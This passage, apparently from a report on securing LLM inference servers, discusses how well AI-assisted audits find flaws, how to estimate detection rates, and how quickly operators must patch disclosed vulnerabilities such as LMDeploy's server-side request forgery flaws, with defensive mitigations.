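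Semgrep sells code scanners and recommends using one to choose what a model should read, so the result favors its business. The test was also harder than Anthropic's, because the models received text and a question, while those in Anthropic's test could run the program and check their guesses. Eight attempts are also few, since a model that finds a flaw in 5% of attempts has about a two-in-three chance of missing it in all eight.

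How an AI auditor is organised may matter more than which model it uses. PentesterLab (2026) describes tests by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. One autonomous system ran for almost 12 hours without finding the flaw, and leading models found it inconsistently. A smaller model run locally found it every time, because Zhang's software made it go through the repository file by file.

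Competitions with planted flaws can measure *d*, the chance that an audit finds a flaw, because the organisers know how many flaws there are. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that finalists in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, detected 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% a year earlier.

An auditor could estimate a team's detection rate by testing it on known flaws. Before the audit, somebody outside the team could make a private copy of vLLM or llama.cpp and undo 12 old security fixes. If the team finds nine of the 12 restored flaws, its detection rate for flaws of those types is about 75%. This estimate is probably too high for unknown flaws, because people have already found the restored ones and a model's training data may include descriptions of them. It would still give a client more information than a clean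 report alone.

### After the report is finished

Even a perfect audit covers only one version of a server. Antiproof lists two of its three SGLang flaws as affecting version 0.5.5 and later, so an audit of the previous version would probably have been right to leave them out. llama.cpp's idle-server flaw also arrived with a new feature. An audit report should name the exact version and the features enabled, and the operator should arrange a new review when an update adds a network port, a file format or a way to run code.

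A fix can be incomplete, as vLLM's developers found with trust_remote_code, and it may not reach every copy of the code. Tokarev and Itach found that the sample code for using llama.cpp in Android apps let one thread free the model's working data while another was using it. A lock covering both operations would prevent this. llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample, but Tokarev and Itach consider the problem only partly fixed because the new native code still shares data between threads without such a lock. Dozens of other projects had copied the old sample, and each must be fixed separately.

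Once a flaw is published, operators also have to patch it before attackers exploit it. In April 2026 the developers of LMDeploy disclosed CVE-2026-33626, a server-side request forgery flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) traces it to a function that fetched images from any address a client supplied, without checking whether the address was internal. Version 0.12.3 added a check.

The security company Sysdig ran a decoy server with the vulnerable version of LMDeploy. In *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), Sysdig reports that somebody tried to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The advisory had already been on LMDeploy's own page for about three days, so an attacker who watched the project closely could have known about the flaw for roughly three and a half days before the attempt. The researchers counted from the later date because project-level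 advisories are hard to search.

No exploit code was public at the time. The researchers think the attacker worked from the advisory, which named the file, the parameter and the missing check, and that a language model could turn such a description into an attack. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. Some were attempts to make the server fetch cloud credentials and contact databases on the same machine, and one tested an unprotected control address that can disconnect the machines in a cluster. This was a single attack on a decoy, so it does not show how many real servers were affected, but an operator who installs updates once a month would have been far too late.

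Installing every fix within hours has its own risks. Cloudflare's engineers point out that a team whose regression tests take a day can meet a two-hour deadline only by skipping them. When the engineers let a model write its own patches, a few of the patches fixed the original bug but broke something else.

OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026), published in July after LMDeploy's earlier fix, describes a way around an address check in versions up to 0.14.0. LMDeploy checked the first address but not any it was redirected to, so a harmless-looking public link could lead it to an internal service. The remedy is to check again after every redirect, as the Kubeflow auditors had advised for a similar flaw in another project. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* reports that the maintainers were silent for 36 days before the flaw was fixed.

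Operators could have limited the damage from both LMDeploy flaws without waiting for a patch. Cloud providers can require a session token before they hand out a machine's credentials, and an attacker cannot get that token just by making the server fetch a link. Limits on outgoing connections keep the server from reaching other machines. The server can still reach databases on its own machine, so they need passwords even if they accept only local connections.
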